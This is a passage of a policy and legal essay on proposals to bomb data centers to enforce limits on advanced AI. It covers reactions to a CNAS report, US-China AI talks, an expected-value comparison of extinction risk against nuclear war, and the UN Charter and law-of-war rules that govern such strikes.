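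The proposal fits Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and earlier in some fields than in others. It would be much harder to sustain if one country's AI systems began improving themselves within a few months. It also conflicts with Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement, which deliberately preserves the threat of force. The two could be combined only if the promise protected permitted projects but not forbidden ones.

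### Reactions to the CNAS report

William Hartung quickly objected to Stokes's suggestion that the US government study strikes on Chinese data centers. He argued that a strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and that its justification would be a guess about how China might later use the buildings. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a report on the dispute by the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒, notes that Stokes also acknowledges the danger of war.

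Stokes and Hartung therefore disagree more about preparing for a bombing than about the bombing itself. Stokes can fairly say that a president who has never studied the option might choose it in a panic. Hartung's objection is stronger on evidence, because a data center that could train an AGI today looks much like one that serves office software.

Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the state-run newspaper Global Times, gave the fiercest reply. In an article published on the Chinese news site ifeng on September 4, 2026, he wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation, starting with American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region. He thought this would not be enough and wanted China to hit targets in the United States too, if necessary with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, which he said would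 cost a few hundred million yuan.

Hu was trying to deter an attack. He argued that the United States might risk one if it thought China would not hit back, and that a firm attitude made war less likely. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. His plan is to fight a conventional war with nuclear weapons in reserve, but conventional and nuclear warheads are hard to tell apart. American officers watching a missile approach would have about half an hour to decide whether to believe it was not nuclear.

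Hu no longer runs a newspaper and said he was writing as a private citizen. A researcher at a Shanghai AI institute also criticized the CNAS idea, and the headline of a September 5 Chinese news report attributed the idea to American anxiety. Neither man speaks for the Chinese government, and Stokes does not speak for Washington. One Chinese-language article that condemned the CNAS report also noted that a think tank's proposal is not an American decision.

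There is no known official Chinese response to the proposal. The defense ministry's published answers to reporters on September 4 and September 14 do not mention it. The ministry does sometimes comment on American think tanks. On September 24 its spokesman gave a two-sentence answer to a question about one that had advised the United States to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan, according to 中国军网's *2026年9月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026).

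China's foreign ministry came closest to giving an official answer on September 14, though its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not discuss military strikes. A reporter had asked him about American AI executives who wanted to slow down frontier development, and about a claim by one of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo said that spreading "threat narratives" served nobody's interests, Xinhua reported.

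The silence shows little about what China would do if the United States attacked. Officials may have seen no reason to respond to a think-tank report, or may have wanted to avoid a quarrel before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States later that month. Hu observed that officials on both sides do not discuss such confrontations in public.

### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments have meanwhile been trying diplomacy. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Its report recommends using such a channel to discuss AGI. The governments were preparing their first formal dialogue on AI safety for mid-September. After the leaders met again that month, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios.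 In November, Trump said in Shenzhen that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but he gave no details.

The United States and China have announced nothing close to a limit on training runs or a right to inspect each other's data centers. An incident channel could still prevent a war. If a fire destroyed a Chinese data center during a crisis, American officials could use the channel to deny causing it, although Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe them.

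Some Chinese scholars want the talks to go further. A paper from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI safety should be an important subject whenever the two countries' leaders meet, because some of the most serious risks cross borders. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI and proposes alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

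### Weighing extinction against nuclear war

In his 2023 article, Yudkowsky went further than any of these proposals. He ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange and accepted some risk of one.

The ranking is easy to defend if it only compares the two disasters. Even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and extinction by definition leaves none. But a government deciding whether to bomb a data center also needs to know how much the strike would change the chance of each. On the simplest view, the strike is worth making only if

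ΔE × H_E > ΔN × H_N

where ΔE is the amount by which the strike lowers the chance of extinction, H_E is the harm of extinction, ΔN is the amount by which it raises the chance of nuclear war, and H_N is the harm of that war. Yudkowsky's ranking says that H_E is larger than H_N. It does not say anything about ΔE or ΔN.

ΔE is the chance that AI causes extinction if nobody attacks, multiplied by the share of that risk the strike would remove. The table shows the calculation for two sets of assumed numbers. Both count only people alive today, and assume that extinction would kill about 8 billion people and a nuclear war would kill 1 billion.

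| | Someone close to Yudkowsky's view | A skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without a strike | 90% | 2% |
| Share of that risk the strike removes | 20% | 5% |
| Fall in the chance of extinction (ΔE) | 18 points | 0.1 point |
| Rise in the chance of nuclear war (ΔN) | 10 points | 10 points |
| Expected lives saved | 1.44 billion | 8 million |
| Expected lives lost | 100 million | 100 million |
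| Result | Strike | Do not strike |

The two people agree completely about the danger of nuclear war and how terrible each disaster would be, yet they reach opposite answers, each by a wide margin. Raising the nuclear war's death toll to 5 billion would not change the first person's mind, since the expected loss would be 500 million.

People usually pay too little attention to how much of the risk a strike would remove. Suppose the first person still puts the chance of extinction at 90 percent but thinks the strike would remove only 1 percent of that risk, because the developer has backups and other companies are close behind. The expected number of lives saved falls to 72 million, and the strike no longer looks worthwhile. Someone as frightened of AI as Yudkowsky could therefore still oppose bombing a particular site. For a single raid on the United States or China, the evidence about copied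 weights and replacement chips makes a figure closer to 1 percent than 20 percent plausible, unless the raid persuades other developers to stop.

Some people would also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. This makes H_E so large that almost any reduction in the risk outweighs a nuclear war and almost any increase is unacceptable. The decision to strike then depends on whether ΔE is positive at all. It might not be, because two nuclear powers that had just exchanged missiles would be in a poor position to agree on AI safety, and each might give its own AI program more money and fewer safeguards.

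People who fear AI the most do not necessarily favor force. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who worried less about threats to humanity and more about falling behind tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasized safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The exercise did not test whether either group would recommend a strike, but it suggests that belief in a large extinction risk can lead to negotiation as easily as to an attack.

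### When the target does not share the estimate

The calculation has a serious gap because the attacker estimates ΔE, while the country under attack determines much of ΔN. A Chinese government that thought the extinction risk was close to zero would see an American strike as an attempt to cripple its economy, with the risk as a pretext. It would retaliate on that basis, largely regardless of whether the United States was sincere.

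Reversing the roles suggests how a nuclear-armed state might respond to an ultimatum over a data center. If China declared that the next large American training run endangered humanity, and threatened to attack the data center unless the United States closed it within six months, hardly any American president would comply. Officials would suspect a bluff and expect further demands if they gave in. They might speed up the project and move the chips somewhere safer. If China then carried out its threat, it would be at war with a country that still did not believe the training run was dangerous.

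Supporters of MIRI's approach can reasonably answer that a treaty is supposed to create the shared belief. The United States and China would agree beforehand on what counts as a forbidden training run, exchange evidence and promise not to retaliate against lawful enforcement. A strike after that would enforce a rule the target had accepted. Governments that took part in inspections for years might also come to see the danger similarly, because they would see the same tests of the same models.

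This answer works best where force is least likely to be needed. If the Chinese government shares the belief and a Chinese company breaks the rules, the police can close the data center. An airstrike becomes an issue only if the government itself is defying the agreement or has left it, and by then the belief is probably no longer shared. The treaty makes that situation less likely, but it does much less to make a strike safe once the situation arises.

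The belief would also have to exist, at least in part, before anyone signed. In 1963, American and Soviet leaders both had reasons to dislike a Chinese bomb, and the Soviet Union had already stopped helping China build one. They still did not agree to act together, because Khrushchev did not think the danger justified a joint operation with his main rival against a fellow communist state. An American president who wanted China's consent to bomb a data center in a third country would face a similar difficulty, and getting its consent to bomb one in China would be much harder.

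## Law, authority and evidence for a strike

The fifth premise is that some rule or authority makes destroying a data center enforcement rather than aggression. International law allows force against another state only in self-defense or with authorization from the UN Security Council. Self-defense is hard to apply to AI because a company can train a dangerous model without planning to attack anyone. The Security Council could authorize a strike, but either the United States or China could veto it.

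### The ban on force and the Caroline test

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 42 lets the Security Council authorize force to keep or restore peace. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs," until the Council has acted. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) notes that the core of these rules is also customary law, which binds every state whatever treaties it has signed. Self-defense must also be proportionate to the threat and necessary, meaning that peaceful measures have failed or would be useless.

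The Charter's wording seems to require a state to wait until it is attacked. Michael Schmitt, who teaches at West Point, concedes in Articles of War's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (2025) that the American delegation read it that way in 1945. But most lawyers now accept that a state may act just before an attack, and they take the limits from the Caroline dispute of 1837. That year British forces destroyed the Caroline, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." The British envoy accepted this rule but disputed Webster's view of the facts, according to Lawfare.

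Lawyers traditionally took this to mean that the enemy had to be about to attack. Schmitt prefers a looser "last window of opportunity" test, under which a state may strike earlier if the enemy intends to attack, is able to, and will soon be impossible to stop. Thomas Oakley, a retired army lawyer, goes further in Articles of War's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He argues that Webster's test was about necessity, and that a state may act if competent intelligence shows an adversary is about to put its weapons out of reach. This turns Barak's worry about a zone of immunity into a legal argument. Schmitt, by contrast, writes that without the Council's approval, no state may use force solely because another is about to acquire a threatening capability.

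### How other governments received the strikes

Israel justified the Osirak raid as self-defense. Twelve days after the raid, all 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn it. *Resolution 487* (1981) calls the raid a clear violation of the Charter. It notes that Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections, which the agency considered satisfactory, and that Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It says Iraq was entitled to redress and calls on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. Israel provided no redress and did not open the facilities, and the Council imposed no sanctions.

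The United States voted to condemn the raid on narrow grounds. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, said her government considered it unlawful solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On that reasoning, a similar raid after failed negotiations might have been acceptable.

The UN Security Council adopted no resolution on Israel's 2007 raid in Syria. In *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Articles of War, 2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, attributes the muted reaction to secrecy by both Israel and Syria. Israel offered no legal justification at the time, so other governments had none to accept or reject.

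In June 2025 Israel told the UN Security Council that attacking Iran had been its last chance to keep the country from getting nuclear weapons. The United States justified its own strikes as defense of Israel, so their legality depends largely on whether Israel's strikes were lawful. At an emergency Council meeting on June 22, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes.

Most lawyers who wrote about the strikes thought them illegal. Gill saw no sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and negotiations were still under way. In *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025), Schmitt found reasonable arguments on both sides. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades and could have hidden a finished bomb underground, but Iran had no bomb and talks were due to resume two days later. An essay from the Center for Ethics and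 the Rule of Law argued more confidently that Israel could lawfully act at what it reasonably believed was the last feasible moment.

The U.S. Department of State's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) defends the 2026 war by arguing that the United States and Israel were already in an armed conflict with Iran, which the ceasefire of June 2025 had only paused. This defense does not rely on an imminent attack, because on this view a state in an ongoing conflict does not have to show imminence before each operation. If that is right, one lawful strike could justify others for years, and a ceasefire would give the target little legal protection.

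Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli law professors, had defended the 2025 strikes as part of a wider war that Iran was waging through allied militias. In *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), they found the 2026 attack much harder to justify, partly because the first strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program and made the danger less urgent. Any policy of repeated strikes has this problem, because the longer one strike delays a program, the weaker the claim that the next is necessary in self-defense.

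Several governments judged the 2026 operation less harshly than the lawyers did. Canada and Australia supported it within hours, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was not the time to lecture allies. But Spain condemned it, and Italy later rejected its legality. In March the Security Council voted 13 to 0 for a resolution that condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbors and did not mention the American and Israeli bombing, according to JNS's *War against Iran*.

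### Has the law changed, or only its enforcement?

Customary law can change if states act in a new way and others accept the new practice as lawful. Schmitt thinks states may also reinterpret a vague rule when circumstances change, provided they do so in good faith and respect the rule's purpose. He counts terrorism and weapons that can strike without warning as such changes. Shany and Cohen suggest that governments may be reviving two older ideas. One is that an illegal war can be legitimate, as many said of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. The other is a right of self-preservation, which 19th-century states claimed took priority over ordinary law. Shany and Cohen consider both ideas open to abuse.

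A reply, Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), argues that the United States and Israel broke the law without trying to change it. They did not propose a new rule that everyone could use, or seek a vote in the Security Council or the General Assembly. Gill adds that most lawyers regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement. Nearly every state would have to accept a change to it, and silence does not count as acceptance.

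The stronger case is that the law has not changed. JNS takes the lack of a Council resolution against the 2026 strikes as a sign that they were lawful, but the United States could have vetoed one. The consequences of breaking the rule have changed, however. In 1981 the United States joined in condemning a preventive strike, and since 2025 it has carried out its own. A government that bombed a data center today might escape punishment, but it could not point to an established right to do so.

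### Is a training run an armed attack?

Even Schmitt's relatively permissive test would rarely permit a strike on a rogue data center. A company that builds a dangerous AI through carelessness does not intend to attack anyone, so a strike on it would not meet the test, however many people the AI might kill. A strike on a government that wanted superintelligence to disarm its rivals would come closer. If the government succeeded, its rivals might have no later chance to act, which fits the idea of a closing window. But they would still need evidence that the government meant to attack them and would soon be able to.

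Another possible excuse is necessity, which international law allows when a state breaks an obligation to escape a grave and imminent peril. In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground outside British territorial waters and began leaking oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. The UN's International Law Commission later cited the bombing in its commentary on necessity. The bombing resembles a strike to stop an AI accident, since its aim was to prevent a disaster that nobody intended. But the wreck had been abandoned, and Britain did not attack another country's territory. The commission's rules do not let necessity excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, so a state that bombed a foreign data center probably could not rely on it.

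The best outcome for an attacker may be that other governments tolerate the strike. Gill thinks governments sometimes excuse unlawful force if a negotiated settlement was practically impossible and the attacker did no more than the emergency required. He doubts that the 2025 strikes on Iran met those conditions. A strike under MIRI's Article XII would come closer to meeting them, because the article makes force a last resort and forbids conquest. But an attacker could not count on tolerance in advance, and the target's government would be free to call the strike aggression and defend itself.

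### When a data center is a lawful target

A state with a lawful reason to use force must still choose targets that the law of armed conflict allows. That law applies as soon as one state attacks another, and it binds attacker and victim equally.

According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Anything else is civilian and may not be deliberately attacked. A data center that processes intelligence or runs targeting software would qualify as a military objective. The armed forces must be using that particular site or planning to, so a contract with its owner is not enough. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the site as civilian.

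These rules are a serious obstacle to enforcing an AI treaty. A commercial data center training a forbidden model may endanger everyone and still contribute nothing to military action. Under the ordinary definition it would be a civilian object, and a treaty clause authorizing force would not by itself turn it into a military objective. Even if a site trained a model that the armed forces now use, once training ends an attacker needs evidence that the building still has a military use or will have one.

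Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. Suppose an army uses a twentieth of a building's servers to plan attacks, and hospitals and shops use the rest. The United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a military objective and would not count the civilian servers inside as collateral damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count them, and would also expect the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as a cyberattack on the army's servers alone. On either view, the attacker must weigh foreseeable deaths, for example if hospitals lose a critical service, but not inconvenience, such as customers being unable to check their bank balances.

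An attack is disproportionate, and therefore unlawful, if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If an army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one site achieves less and so justifies less harm to civilians. The same reasoning would apply to an AI model with a safe copy of its weights in another country.

Iran said the Amazon data centers it hit in March 2026 supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. The Just Security analysis found no public evidence of this, and noted that American rules generally require government data to stay in the United States or on US military bases. It concluded that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that outsiders lacked the facts for a final judgment. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) called the attacks likely war crimes. The arms researcher Vincent Boulanin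 told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful.

American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran a few days later. According to SMEX, one reportedly had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which would make the strike on it easier to justify. Moffet and Travers thought there was too little information to judge. They want governments to keep military computing in separate buildings, which would protect civilians and make it easier to tell what a site is for.

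### Treaties, outsiders and the veto

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to it, a rule stated in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear bombs. A country outside MIRI's agreement could likewise build a forbidden data center without violating the agreement. The members can promise not to retaliate against one another for attacking the data center, but they cannot waive that country's right not to be attacked. The UN Charter also takes priority over any treaty that conflicts with it.

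The law is less clear for members, because a state may consent to foreign forces acting on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member country over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but the union has never used this power to send troops against a government's will. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given in a treaty still counts if the government objects at the time of the strike. A state that had left MIRI's agreement would have a stronger objection.

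The Security Council could bind states that stay outside a treaty, since its binding decisions apply to every UN member. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups, regardless of which treaties those states had joined. A similar resolution could ban large unmonitored AI clusters and authorize force against them. It would need nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

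If the great powers agreed, the UN Security Council could authorize a strike on a data center in a smaller country without a powerful ally. But the Charter also lets each permanent member veto enforcement of a ban against itself. Most of the computing power in known large clusters is in the United States, so the American veto alone could protect most of it.

Permanent members of the UN Security Council have sometimes cited old resolutions as authority for new strikes. The United States and Britain justified Operation Desert Fox in 1998 by arguing that Iraq's obstruction of inspectors had revived the Council's earlier permission to use force. Russia and China rejected this argument. A resolution on data centers would therefore have to specify who decides whether a breach has happened, or any member able to strike could make that decision itself.

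Some lawyers would turn to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Under the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, the Assembly can recommend collective measures when the Security Council is deadlocked. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* calls it plausible that the Assembly could support the use of force this way, but other lawyers dispute it. A vote might make a strike on a permanent member's data center more legitimate, but it would not make the strike safer.

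An American president would also need authority at home. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents of both parties have claimed that they can order limited strikes without its approval. After the June 2025 attack on Iran, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against advancing a bill to bar further hostilities.

### What a striker would have to prove

A government that wants to describe its strike as enforcement has to show that the site exists, what it is used for, and that this use is forbidden. For a gigawatt data center, only the site's existence is easy to show. A power company's records can show that the chips are busy, but not what they are computing.

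A reactor's design reveals more about its purpose. Al Kibar's design pointed to plutonium production, though American officials could not tell from it whether Syria had a wider weapons program.

Factories with both civilian and military uses are a closer comparison for AI. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. American officials relied heavily on a soil sample that they said contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The plant made a large share of Sudan's medicines, and the United States never publicly proved that the plant had made anything else.

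Mistakes are more likely when permitted sites greatly outnumber forbidden ones. Suppose there are 200 large unmonitored data centers in the world, and two are training forbidden models. An intelligence method correctly flags 95 percent of forbidden sites but also wrongly flags 5 percent of permitted ones. It would flag about 12 sites, about 10 of them permitted, so a flagged site would have only a 16 percent chance of being forbidden. If a second, equally accurate and fully independent method also flagged the site, the chance would rise to 78 percent, and a third such method would raise it to nearly 99 percent. But if all three depended on the same informant, the chance might hardly rise. A secret graphite reactor is much less likely than an unmonitored data center to have an innocent explanation, so analysts start with better odds.

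Schmitt would let a state act on less certain evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic, as long as its judgment is reasonable. This standard is sensible when the threat is a nuclear attack but risky when it is AI. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could use it to justify bombing a site with a 16 percent chance of being a forbidden data center. Strikes on such sites would hit, on average, about five permitted data centers for each forbidden one.

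MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem, because a member would need to show only that the chips are there without inspectors. This is much easier to prove, but it is evidence only of a breach. An attacker needs evidence of danger to show that force is necessary and proportionate.

The attacker must also have the evidence before it strikes. Iranian state television said the attacks on Amazon were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. According to the Just Security analysis, nobody may attack a building to find out whether it is a military objective.

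Someone other than the attacker should ideally judge the evidence. The IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked in June 2025. But the finding concerned undeclared nuclear material and poor cooperation, not the building of a bomb, and it did not authorize force. The agency's rules call for reporting such a breach to the Security Council. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council reviews a strike only afterwards, when the strike may have destroyed much of the evidence about what the chips were doing.

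### Agreements not to attack

Governments have also tried to protect nuclear facilities by agreeing not to attack them. In a 1988 agreement that took effect in January 1991, India and Pakistan each promised not to damage the other's nuclear installations, directly or indirectly, or encourage anyone else to do so. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material.

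The agreement does not provide for inspections or require either country to limit its weapons program. Each side decides what to put on its yearly list of sites, and each reportedly left out an enrichment plant in the first exchange. The agreement's limited terms may be why it has lasted, since neither government had to trust the other's description of what a site was for.

The IAEA's member states have tried to establish a wider rule. Their General Conference passed resolutions in 1985 and 1990 that treat armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of international law. These resolutions are not binding, and an attacker can always deny that its target was peaceful. In September 2025 Iran proposed a new resolution against such attacks but withdrew it under American pressure.

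Data centers have no equivalent agreement. The closest proposal is Mazarr's suggestion that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that UN expert groups have produced nonbinding norms against cyber operations that damage critical public infrastructure. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem" that would mark the computer systems of hospitals and aid organizations as protected, much as a red cross marks an ambulance. Neither the norms nor the emblem would protect an ordinary AI company from a missile strike.

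A non-attack agreement for data centers could copy India and Pakistan's exchange of site lists and add inspections. Each government would list its large data centers and admit inspectors, and the others would promise not to attack any site that passed. A government that expected inspection to make its data centers safer would have less reason to refuse it. Resolution 487 called the raid on Osirak a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections, and Iran now says it fears that inspectors' findings will help the United States choose targets.

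The protection would have to end if the government expelled the inspectors or used a listed site for forbidden work. Losing it would not make an attack lawful, because the Charter's ban on force would still apply. A government could also list its ordinary data centers and leave out the one it used for forbidden work.
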